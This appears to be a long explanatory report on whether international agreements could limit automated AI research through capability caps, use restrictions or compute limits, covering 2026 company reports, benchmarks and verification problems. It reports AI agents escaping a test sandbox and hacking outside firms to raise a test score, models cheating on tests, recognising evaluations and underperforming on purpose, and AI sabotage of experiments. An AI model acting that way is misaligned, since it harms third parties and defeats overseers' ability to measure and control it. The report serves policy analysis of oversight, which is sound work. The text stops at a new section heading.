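# Limiting automated AI research by international agreement: model ability, research use or compute

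## What would an agreement on automated AI research limit, and why is one being discussed?

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to do AI research and development tasks, such as proposing ideas, writing code, running experiments and interpreting the results. The companies that build the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, already use their own models for much of this work. A better model can help build a still better one, and some researchers, executives and officials want governments to be able to slow that process by international agreement.

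An agreement to limit automated AI research could take three forms. A capability cap would forbid anyone to develop or possess a model whose ability at AI research exceeds a set level. A use restriction would allow such models but ban or limit their use for AI research. A compute limit would restrict the resource all this research depends on, meaning the chips that train and run AI models and the calculations those chips perform. No government has yet signed any such agreement.

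### The research loop

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that determine how it responds to input. Training changes the parameters until the model does better at some task, such as predicting text or solving programming problems. Inference is running the finished model to get answers or actions. Training and inference use the same sorts of chips. Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP (one FLOP is one arithmetic operation).

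AI research is largely a search for better ways to train models. It draws on researchers, compute, training data and algorithms from earlier work. In Anthropic's June 2026 report *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark divide the work into engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing training) and research proper (deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and choosing what to try next).

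A hypothetical laboratory has 500 researchers, a finished model called Model A, and 100,000 H100-equivalents (hardware that matches the performance of 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips). One researcher suspects that the order of a model's training data affects how well it learns mathematics. A few years ago, the researcher would have spent a week writing code to find out. Now agents, which are copies of Model A that act on their own over many steps, write the code in an hour, start forty small training runs on a few hundred chips, and discard thirty-seven of the results. They test the remaining three again at ten times the scale. After some months of this work, the laboratory has a few dozen improvements. It then commits most of its chips for several weeks to one large training run that combines all the improvements and produces Model B.

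The laboratory starts using Model B in its own work, perhaps long before any customer sees it. This is internal deployment, the use of a model inside the organisation that built it, whether or not the public can use it too. Such use is already considerable. In mid-August 2026, the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day, at the prices outside developers pay, and a researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000, according to OpenAI figures in The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

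The loop then starts again from a better position, with Model B doing the work. If agents took over every step, including choosing what to try, the laboratory would have reached recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without people.

### Where each limit would act

A capability cap applies to Model B itself. Evaluators test the model during or after the large training run, and if it does AI research better than the agreed level, the laboratory must weaken it, delete it or leave it unfinished. The laboratory can keep using Model A, which falls under the level, and the 500 researchers can keep working.

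Under a use restriction, the laboratory keeps Model B and may sell it to hospitals and banks, but faces limits on using AI for AI research. The rule might deny agents permission to launch training runs, require a person to approve each experiment, or keep AI out of AI research altogether. The imagined experiment shows why such a rule is difficult to apply, because code that reorders training data looks much like code that reorders anything else.

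Limits on compute apply equally whether people or agents come up with the ideas. A compute cap restricts how much compute the laboratory may own or use for any purpose. With 50,000 H100-equivalents instead of 100,000, it has to choose between the small experiments, the large training run and the inference that runs its agents. A compute allocation rule sets a minimum or maximum share of compute for a given purpose, without limiting the total. If 70% of the 100,000 H100-equivalents must serve outside customers, 30,000 remain for everything in the loop.

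### Better algorithms on the same chips

Algorithmic progress is any improvement in methods that gives the same performance with less compute, or better performance with the same compute. If a training run uses C FLOP of compute and the laboratory's methods are A times as efficient as today's, the resulting model performs roughly as well as one trained with A × C FLOP using today's methods.

Suppose an agreement freezes C at 10^26 FLOP. Three discoveries, each of which halves the compute needed for a given result, raise A to 8. The laboratory can now use the same chips to train a model that would once have taken 8 × 10^26 FLOP. Discoveries can also make inference more efficient. If a new design halves the compute needed for an hour of an agent's work, the same chips can run twice as many agents to look for the next discovery.

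One use of automated research is to make AI training more efficient. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. It reports that the average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Anthropic warns that these figures don't measure the speedup of real training, because they depend on how inefficient the starting code is. But this kind of work could continue even if the number of chips were fixed.

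A compute cap therefore limits compute but leaves algorithms free to improve. How much that matters depends on whether algorithms can improve without more compute. In his essay *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) treats new algorithms largely as discoveries made on the way to larger scale, and holds that "meaningful algorithmic progress tends to correlate with access to compute". If so, fewer chips would also slow discovery, though researchers disagree about how strong the link is. A capability cap avoids this problem because it applies to the finished model, however the laboratory built it. A use restriction targets the agents that make the discoveries. But inspectors can count chips, whereas a model's ability and its use are not objects they can count.

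### Why the question became practical in 2026

Calls to slow AI down predate this discussion. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* mentions a 2023 open letter that asked for a six-month pause and was signed by Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, among others. In 2026 the leading AI companies began to publish evidence that their models were speeding up their research, and to ask for a way to slow down.

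Anthropic's June report started the discussion. By May, the company's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, but it still lagged well behind people in choosing which goals to pursue. Favaro and Clark argue that AI research can accelerate without closing this gap, because most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. They describe one future in which the trend stalls, which they think is unlikely, and another in which AI does most of the work while people set the direction, which they think is where things are heading. A further step would be full recursive self-improvement, where the pace would no longer depend on human researchers, only on the supply of compute (C) and how quickly AI found more efficient algorithms (A).

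Anthropic concludes from this that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". The company expects that it would slow or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, but a company that stopped alone would mostly change who was in front. Anthropic sets demanding conditions for a joint pause. Several well-resourced laboratories in several countries would have to stop on the same terms, each able to check the others, with agreement in advance on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who judges disputes.

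OpenAI followed on 8 June with *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026). Altman and Pachocki expect AI doing AI research to determine the pace of progress within a few years, and think that by March 2028 AI systems may do a significant fraction of OpenAI's research alongside its staff. They want an international organisation that could, among other things, slow frontier development when needed. The same plan lists an automated AI researcher as one of the company's three main goals, because they think they will need AI's help with alignment, the hard research problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend.

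On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and broken into at least two outside companies, including the model-sharing platform Hugging Face (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). The agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its training.

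A week later, on 28 July, employees of the leading companies published a short statement, "Pacing the Frontier", which thezvi's commentary *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reprints in full. The signatories write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. They see a real risk that progress in capabilities "rapidly accelerates beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They say that society "may need the option to buy time", but that competition discourages every company and country from slowing alone, and that the tools for a joint slowdown do not exist. They ask the US government to back an international effort to build the technology and institutions that would let governments and companies "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research.

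The signatories asked for a way to slow down but did not say when it should be used. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, stresses that the statement does not ask any company to slow down now. The statement also leaves "pace" undefined, which probably helped it attract signatories. The word could cover a capability cap, a use restriction or a compute limit.

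The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list on the first day, when it had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Of the total, 533 were from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. By early August, the list had 1,324 signatories (Willison, 2026). One tally that thezvi quotes, which uses staff numbers from LinkedIn, estimates that signatories make up about 10% of staff at Anthropic, 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google DeepMind. The signatories' seniority gives the list more weight than their number does. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies.

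By September some of the signatories had gone further. Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that on 12 September Amodei called for an immediate slowdown, warning that within six to twelve months swarms of rogue agents might be able to take over much of the internet. Altman and Musk agreed within a day.

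### Who wants a limit, and who does not

Some people think the option to pace AI research is far too weak. *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers'* (Nolan, 2025) describes an open letter from October 2025 whose signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that could exceed the intelligence of all humanity, until it is reliably safe and controllable. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, reviewed "Pacing the Frontier" clause by clause and found it weak. Soares says that experts disagree over whether AI has a 2–20% chance of destroying civilisation or one above 90%, and that engineers who disagreed like that about a bridge would close it. Soares also doubts that security measures or oversight could contain a system that is improving itself. On this view, a limit that lets research continue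 at a controlled speed fails even if inspectors can verify it perfectly.

The people who want the option of a slowdown are a more varied group. Dean Ball of OpenAI does not know whether one will ever be necessary, but he thinks it is negligent to have no plan for it, and he would start with only the United States and China. Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, wants preparations that could support anything up to an indefinite ban.

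The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, has tried to specify what "pacing" would involve. It proposes that policymakers identify which automated research activities pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. Once a company crossed a threshold, incentives would encourage it to shift chips and staff towards serving customers, building new applications or making further automation safer. This is in effect a compute allocation rule triggered by what the company uses AI for. IFP expects that research paced this way might still advance much faster than research does today.

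Other people doubt that automation will change the speed of progress much. IFP lists their reasons: full automation might only keep the present trend going, training data might run short, and skill at problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, might not carry over to messy real-world tasks. As of August 2026, independent benchmarks from the research organisation Epoch AI showed no recent speedup, but Anthropic's own benchmarks did. Both sets of results predate the autumn's models. Huxiu's *递归自我改进（RSI）成为AI新热词* (2026), an article on a Chinese business and technology site, adds two technical obstacles: catastrophic forgetting, in which new training wipes out old skills, and the difficulty of automating research judgement.

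If these doubters are right, a capability cap or a use restriction would achieve little but perhaps also do little harm. A compute cap would still do significant harm, because it would leave fewer chips for every other use of AI.

Others oppose the whole idea. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, says the choice between safety and innovation is a false one. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya read Amodei's September essay as a case for stopping open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic. A Huxiu article argues that safety reviews keep competitors out because only the largest companies can afford them, but it also points out that Nvidia's objections protect its chip sales. Self-interest on either side doesn't settle whether the danger is real, but it is a good reason to ask who would gain and who would lose from a given limit.

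President Donald Trump's statements on AI have been mixed. In September he blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. On 20 November, the day after meeting President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, he said the two had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. China's record of the meeting adds little detail, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026).

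Chinese statements are also mixed. When American executives called for a slowdown, the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun answered that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, as Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) reports. Yet TC260, the country's main standards body for cybersecurity and AI, has described a self-accelerating trend towards recursive self-improvement whose speed and direction may escape human control, as MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* shows. In November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published a warning that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival. As jacquesthibs notes, the *Qiushi* article does not call for a slowdown, and the Chinese developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

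Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit?* (2026) argues that China has little reason to slow down when it has nearly caught up. In March 2026, the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7%. This argument seems right for a cap that froze each country's current stock of chips, since that would preserve the American hardware advantage. It seems weaker for a cap on model ability, which would let China catch up with the United States and then hold both at the same level.

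### Yardsticks

Negotiators will have to ask the same questions about each limit, including how verifiable it is, meaning how well an outsider can establish that a party complies. Anthropic distinguishes verifiability from detectability, which is a lower standard because noticing some breaches is easier than showing that there are none. The company thinks even detection will be hard, because a laboratory can hide a training run far more easily than an army can hide a missile silo.

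Enforcement burden covers the inspectors, equipment, access to commercial and military secrets, and power to act when someone breaks the rule. A burden that barely affects a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars may put a small company out of business.

Ease of evasion overlaps with verifiability, but a limit that inspectors can verify can still be evaded. A laboratory that doubles the efficiency of its algorithms under a compute cap escapes much of the cap's effect without breaking it, so inspectors will find no violation. Other evasions do break the limit, such as using covert compute (chips that inspectors do not know about or cannot monitor).

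The slowing effect is how much later a given level of AI arrives than it would have without the limit. This delay is the purpose of the agreement, and it is probably the hardest of these quantities to estimate because nobody knows how fast unrestricted automated research would go.

Finally, a limit could block benign uses of AI. IFP wants any policy to avoid slowing the spread of existing AI capabilities, and to speed it up if possible. A compute cap could easily fail that test by taking chips from hospitals as well as laboratories. Safety research is a harder case. If Altman and Pachocki are right that alignment researchers need AI's help, a ban on using AI for AI research would take that help away. Negotiators could make an exception for safety research, but inspectors would then have to distinguish it from other AI research.

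## Can tests show whether a model is able to do AI research?

A capability cap requires a score for a model's ability at AI research, a threshold on the same scale, and good reason to believe that a model scoring below the threshold really is below it. Benchmarks provide many scores, and AI companies have written their own thresholds, but it is much harder to be confident that a low score reflects a model's actual ability.

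Part of the difficulty is that existing benchmarks came into use among developers who wanted high scores. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a paper from the research organisation GovAI, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) expect companies with strong results to publish them because they help with marketing and recruiting. Under a cap, a developer with billions of dollars invested in a model would instead want it to score just below the limit.

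A cap may not require a precise measure of every model's ability. Davidson (2025), in *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress*, argues that a test only has to rule out a sudden, large acceleration. A laboratory could choose ten AI research tasks and argue that a model unable to do five of them on its own won't speed research up much. When models come close to passing, testers write harder tasks. This standard seems sensible for an international rule too, but it depends on testers writing harder tasks fast enough, which they have struggled to do.

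### Research tasks with a score

The most direct test gives models and human experts the same piece of research engineering and a time limit. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, piloted a variant in which people work with the AI. For *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave them eight hours of active working time to make the same fine-tuning script run faster (fine-tuning is extra training of a finished model). Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that participants with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

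Random assignment makes the pilot better evidence than asking researchers how much a model helps them. But the pilot covers only one task with a clear score, and it compares two models with each other, so it doesn't measure an absolute level of ability that a treaty could specify. Chan and colleagues point out that skilled participants are expensive to recruit and that human performance is harder to reproduce than a model's, which makes results from different years difficult to compare.

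Replication tests measure whether a model can reproduce the results of published research. Their advantage is that the right answer already exists, but they quickly became too easy. Anthropic reports that AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time on one such benchmark in 2024 and had saturated it fifteen months later, meaning that the best models scored so close to the maximum that the benchmark could no longer distinguish between them.

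Tasks that reward faster training have no maximum score, so they stay useful as tests for longer. On Anthropic's version, the average speed-up reached about 52 times in April 2026. Another such task is the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, in which a model tries to speed up the training of a small language model. Claude Mythos 5.2 did so well on it that METR (2026) judged the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. METR was uncertain but still thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development, so a very high score on a speed-up task evidently does not settle whether a model can do this.

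The question stays open because research also takes judgement, which is harder to score. Anthropic took difficult moments from real research sessions and compared Claude's choice of next step with the human researcher's. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude matched the human's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026. In another Anthropic experiment, on an open problem in AI safety, Claude closed 97% of a performance gap, while two human researchers closed 23% in a similar time, as IFP also notes.

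METR's results from November 2026 are less favourable to the models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, tested public models on a wider set of tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that some of these tasks called for judgement. One task was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Another was to score philosophical arguments, which the models did worse than people.

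The two sets of results can both be right. Picking the better of two next steps is easier than inventing a worthwhile project, and Anthropic's safety problem gave the models a numerical score to improve. This unevenness matters a great deal for a cap on model ability. Favaro and Clark think AI research can accelerate while models still lag in judgement, so a cap that applies only once models show good judgement might come too late. A cap based on engineering scores would apply early, but to models that programmers everywhere use, because ordinary software work needs the same skills.

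### Time horizons and combined indices

METR's best-known measure puts tasks of very different kinds on one scale. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take on tasks that the model completes half the time. Researchers first time skilled people on a large set of tasks. They then run the model on the same tasks and fit a curve to its successes and failures:

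P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β · log₂(h/t)))

Here t is the time a human needs for the task, h is the model's horizon, and β is how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and the model succeeds half the time. A horizon of 12 hours therefore means that the model succeeds half the time on tasks that take a human 12 hours, not that it works for 12 hours or can do everything a person does in that time.

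The time horizon depends heavily on the success rate required. With h = 12 hours and β = 0.4, the same curve gives an 80% horizon of about 65 minutes. When Chan and colleagues wrote, the most advanced model had a similar 80% horizon of 1 hour 10 minutes. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* describes the 80% figure as more useful for deciding how much work an agent can do without review. A treaty that capped the time horizon at eight hours without naming a success rate would leave the limit largely undefined.

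A bigger problem is that the measurements are imprecise. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that METR put the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Under a cap of 24 hours, this model could be well below the limit or far above it. Cotra says the interval is so wide because the suite had few very long tasks, often with guessed instead of measured human times, and because the best models had nearly saturated it. METR had already raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31 in January 2026, but a few months later Claude Mythos Preview reached "at least" 16 hours, at the top of what METR could measure without new tasks. The update in November added much longer tasks.

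Longer tasks are slow and expensive to calibrate. If a task takes an expert a month, each human attempt uses a month of expert time, and a reliable average needs several attempts. The Next Web reports that the doubling time of horizons has recently fallen from seven months to about four. At that pace, if a suite's longest task is four times the best model's horizon, the best horizon will match that task's length in about eight months.

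Horizons measured on benchmarks may also overstate what models do at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares them with data that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside the companies. At 80% success, extrapolations from benchmark scores were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times longer than Google's. Real work is messier than benchmark tasks and has vaguer goals. The comparison is a good reason not to read a benchmark horizon literally, but a weaker reason not to use one as a threshold. A threshold can still work if benchmarks overstate every model's horizon by the same factor. It becomes less reliable if the factor changes over time or differs between developers, and Naam finds that the gap is growing.

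The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks to try to avoid saturation. It uses a statistical model to estimate a difficulty for each benchmark and an ability for each AI model, based on the values that best fit all the scores together. When AI models score near the maximum on an old benchmark, newer benchmarks extend the same scale. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro Preview a score of 154.0, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. It also finds that the best score has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before.

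An index like this is probably harder to max out, or to game through a single test, than the other available measures. But it measures general ability, so a cap on it would restrict models that excel at law and medicine as well as models that excel at AI research.

### When the tests ran out

By the time of Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, most of its tests of autonomy were saturated. To judge the model's research ability, the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It objected to the survey's small sample and to the coarseness and framing of the questions, which its own earlier research had found people answer poorly. METR also thought the argument missed the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research well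 before automating all of it.

By August, Anthropic's best task-based tests of AI research had saturated too, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on the site ai.rud.is. The company still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence. Anthropic has some of the strongest models and says it wants to measure them, yet it had no task-based test left that could show that one of them was safely below an ability threshold.

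### Ability and actual use

Another approach is to look at what AI already does inside a company. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). People still supervised the work, and the estimate relied on ratings from Anthropic's own models.

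The rise is striking even if the ratings are rough. But the share is a flawed basis for a cap, because how much a model is used doesn't always reflect how able it is. A company could keep a very able model idle until the inspectors leave, or give a mediocre one a lot of routine work. The share also depends on what counts as leading. If a researcher approves each plan that Claude proposes, two honest people could disagree about whether Claude or the researcher led the work.

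GovAI's paper proposes 14 metrics, meant to make up for one another's weaknesses. Some are experiments, including research benchmarks, comparisons between people, AI systems and mixed teams, and measurements of the yearly fall in the compute needed for a given result. Surveys would ask staff how much AI helps them and how it is used in important decisions, such as whether to start a training run. Companies would also record how researchers spend their time, how many faults turn up in AI-written work, and how often AI systems try to subvert research, for instance by sabotaging an experiment. The remaining metrics, which cover the whole organisation, are researcher headcount, how compute is divided between activities, the share of spending that goes on compute, and the list of actions that AI may take without human approval.

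Several of these metrics could warn of automation that a benchmark would miss. If a laboratory's inference for its own use grows quickly while its research headcount falls, agents are probably replacing people. Chan and colleagues want governments to set up confidential reporting for the most sensitive metrics. But of the 14, only the research benchmarks and the comparisons with people measure how well a particular model does research, which is what a capability cap depends on. Most of the others are better suited to a rule on use.

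METR carried out the deepest outside study of these questions so far at Anthropic between August and October 2026. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data and interviews with staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

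The main public measurement behind this was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Scores since October 2025 had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gave 1.4. METR suggests two possible explanations for this lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the result.

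The findings depended heavily on access to unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who saw only the released models could reasonably argue that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old pace. The unreleased models rule that out, and adding them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Treaty inspectors would need at least as much access as METR had, and other governments would have to trust their findings without seeing the evidence behind them.

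### The companies' own thresholds

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a safety framework, a policy that defines dangerous levels of model ability and the precautions required at each level.

Anthropic's threshold, in the version in force since July 2026, has two conditions, which Cotra (2026) summarises in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. First, Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. Second, the acceleration must plausibly come from AI doing the research, not from growth in compute or other inputs.

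The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two levels of ability in AI research. A model reaches "High" when its effect, compared with 2024, is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant. OpenAI must then meet a stronger security standard. "Critical" means fully automated AI research. Evidence for it would be an agent better than human research scientists, or several months in which developing a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024. If a model reached this level, OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

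The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also has two levels. A model reaches the first if its use has accelerated AI progress substantially beyond historical rates. It reaches the second if it could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly comparable cost. The framework calls for stronger protection against model theft at both levels, with a stricter standard at the second.

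A speed threshold measures what people fear, but it is an awkward basis for a cap because speed is a property of a whole laboratory, including its staff and chips, rather than of a model. A model that doubled the pace of research at Anthropic would not do the same in a hospital. A change in speed also takes a long time to detect. Davidson's warning sign is three years' worth of progress in 18 months, a window he made long so that a lucky run wouldn't trigger it. If a treaty took 18 months to decide whether a model was legal, the model's owner would have replaced it by then.

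The choice of baseline also matters. Epoch AI estimates that progress sped up by 90% in 2024, and associates this with reasoning models and reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward). That acceleration would nearly have triggered a rule that treated the pace from 2022 to 2024 as normal, even though AI was not yet doing much research.

No one knows how much a given speed-up in researchers' work would speed up overall progress. Cotra treats progress as growth in A × C, algorithmic efficiency multiplied by training compute. Suppose improvements in A supplied 60% of the old growth and C supplied 40%. To double overall growth while C grows as before, A has to supply 160% of the old total, so it must grow 2.7 times as fast. Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour in Cotra's simple model has to speed up by the square of that,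 about 7 times. Cotra gives a range of 4 to 9, then raises the guess to about 10 because easy discoveries run out. That is close to the 12 times that Anthropic staff report informally. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a guess of 5 times. Anthropic had earlier estimated that doubling would take roughly ten times the uplift it then observed, or about 40 times. Because these estimates range from 5 to 40, a threshold stated in staff productivity could correspond to very different rates of progress.

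Anthropic was close to its own threshold in 2026. Its public report in August described the speed-up from AI as considerable but less than 2 times. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, which gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure might plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, and found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

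Anthropic wrote in its filing for a stock-market listing, around the start of November, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who did not work on METR's assessment, thinks the same evidence shows that Anthropic has already crossed it. They disagree over a few hundredths of a multiplier whose confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. The people in this dispute mostly trust one another, and the rule is one that Anthropic wrote for itself and revised in July. Between governments that don't trust one another, an equally small difference could lead to an accusation of cheating.

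### Why a low score proves little

A test result is the best performance that testers managed to get out of a model. Success shows that the model can do the task, unless it cheated or had seen the answers in training. Failure may mean that the model lacks the ability, or that the testers didn't find the way to bring it out. Scores are therefore roughly lower bounds on ability, which makes them much more useful to a developer proving that a product works than to an inspector trying to prove that a model lacks an ability.

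Elicitation is the effort testers put into bringing out the most a model can do, and it is always limited. Chan and colleagues warn that results depend on the set-up and on the scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts. For this reason, Davidson wants testers to have the best scaffolding available. But scaffolding can improve a lot within months, so a model that passed a test could later exceed a cap with no change to its parameters. The cap would have to require retesting, or a safety margin for future improvements in scaffolding.

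Differences in compute widen the gap further. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's rough claim that AI companies run their models with something like 10,000 times as much compute as outsiders do. An inspector with a normal budget is clearly testing a weaker system than the laboratory uses.

Most benchmarks test one agent on one task, but a laboratory can run thousands of copies that divide up the work and check each other's results. When OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment in July, several instances of unreleased models worked together. One agent's score is weak evidence of what a thousand can do, and testing a thousand costs about a thousand times as much.

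Frontier models increasingly notice when people are evaluating them and change their behaviour, according to Chan and colleagues. A model might then do worse than it could because its developer trained it to, or because a low score would serve its own goals. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the chance that models have stronger covert abilities, and recognise evaluations more often, than the company believes.

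Testers have some ways to check whether a model is underperforming on purpose. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes using AI to review GPT-5's written reasoning, which helped METR judge that the model was probably not doing so. The review also found many cases of cheating, which would raise scores. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions meant to show that the results weren't misleading. Both methods need the developer's help, and the first assumes that a model's written reasoning reflects how it reaches its answers.

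A stronger reply is to train the model further on the tested task. Training rewards success, so even a fairly short period should bring out an ability the model already has, and a score that jumps after very little training suggests that the ability was already there. This works best where success is easy to check and the model sometimes succeeds before the extra training. If the model never makes a real attempt, there is nothing to reward, and testers would need good examples for it to imitate. Such examples are scarce for open-ended research judgement. Further training also requires access to the model's parameters, which developers guard closely, and too much of it teaches the model something new, so the results no longer show what the original model could do.

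### Setting the line when scores are uncertain

Even a fair test of a cooperative model has random error. Suppose a treaty bans models whose true research ability is above 100 on some index. Developers submit 50 legal models with a true ability of 95 and 50 illegal models with a true ability of 105. Each model's test score is its true ability plus a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. Inspectors ban any model that scores above a trigger, which can differ from the legal limit of 100.

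With the trigger at 100, inspectors wrongly ban a legal model if the test overstates its score by more than 5 points, and wrongly pass an illegal one if the test understates its score by more than 5. Each error happens about 16% of the time, so inspectors misjudge 8 models in each group.

| Trigger | Legal models wrongly banned (of 50) | Illegal models wrongly passed (of 50) | Illegal models wrongly passed if every score is 5 points too low |
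|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 25 | 1 | 8 |
| 100 | 8 | 8 | 25 |
| 105 | 1 | 25 | 42 |

Lowering the trigger to 95 catches nearly every illegal model but also bans half the legal ones. Raising it to 105 spares nearly every legal model but misses half the illegal ones. No trigger eliminates both errors, so the choice depends on which error is worse. Someone who thinks one illegal model could be catastrophic will want 95, but a company whose legal product fails the test will object. Seismologists estimating the yield of underground nuclear tests faced the same trade-off.

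The last column adds weak elicitation, where testers fail to bring out a model's full ability. If they miss 5 points of every model's ability, half the illegal models pass at a trigger of 100. Averaging four independent tests of each model halves the random error, which cuts the mistakes in each group from 8 to about 1 when scores are right on average. But averaging doesn't correct scores that average 5 points too low, so half the illegal models still pass.

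Retakes also favour the developer. An illegal model has a 16% chance of passing a single test when the trigger is 100. If the developer can resubmit it and the errors are independent, its chance of passing at least once in five attempts is 58%. A treaty would have to limit attempts or count all the scores, including those from the developer's private trial runs.

Tests can be less accurate when they are used to compare models, because an error that affects every score equally cancels out. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), Aaron Scher, a researcher at MIRI, lists 28 mechanisms for checking limits on AI research. One uses such comparisons to look for gains in a developer's models that its declared work can't explain. If a new model was built with the same compute and approved methods as the last one but scores far higher, inspectors have a reason to ask what changed.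 Scher also lists preventing the development of models able to do AI research, though as a measure that makes compliance easier to trust and not as verification in the usual sense.

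## Can research ability be removed while general coding and reasoning ability stays?

Suppose a test finds that Model B, the imagined laboratory's new model, does AI research better than a capability cap allows. The laboratory would like to remove that ability and keep everything its customers pay for. But AI research mostly uses general coding and reasoning skills. To speed up a training run, an agent reads unfamiliar code, finds the slow part, rewrites it, runs a test and decides whether the improvement is real. It would do the same to speed up a hospital's booking system. Only part of the work requires knowledge specific to AI research, such as how neural networks learn, and a model can look some of that up.

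### How closely research scores follow general scores

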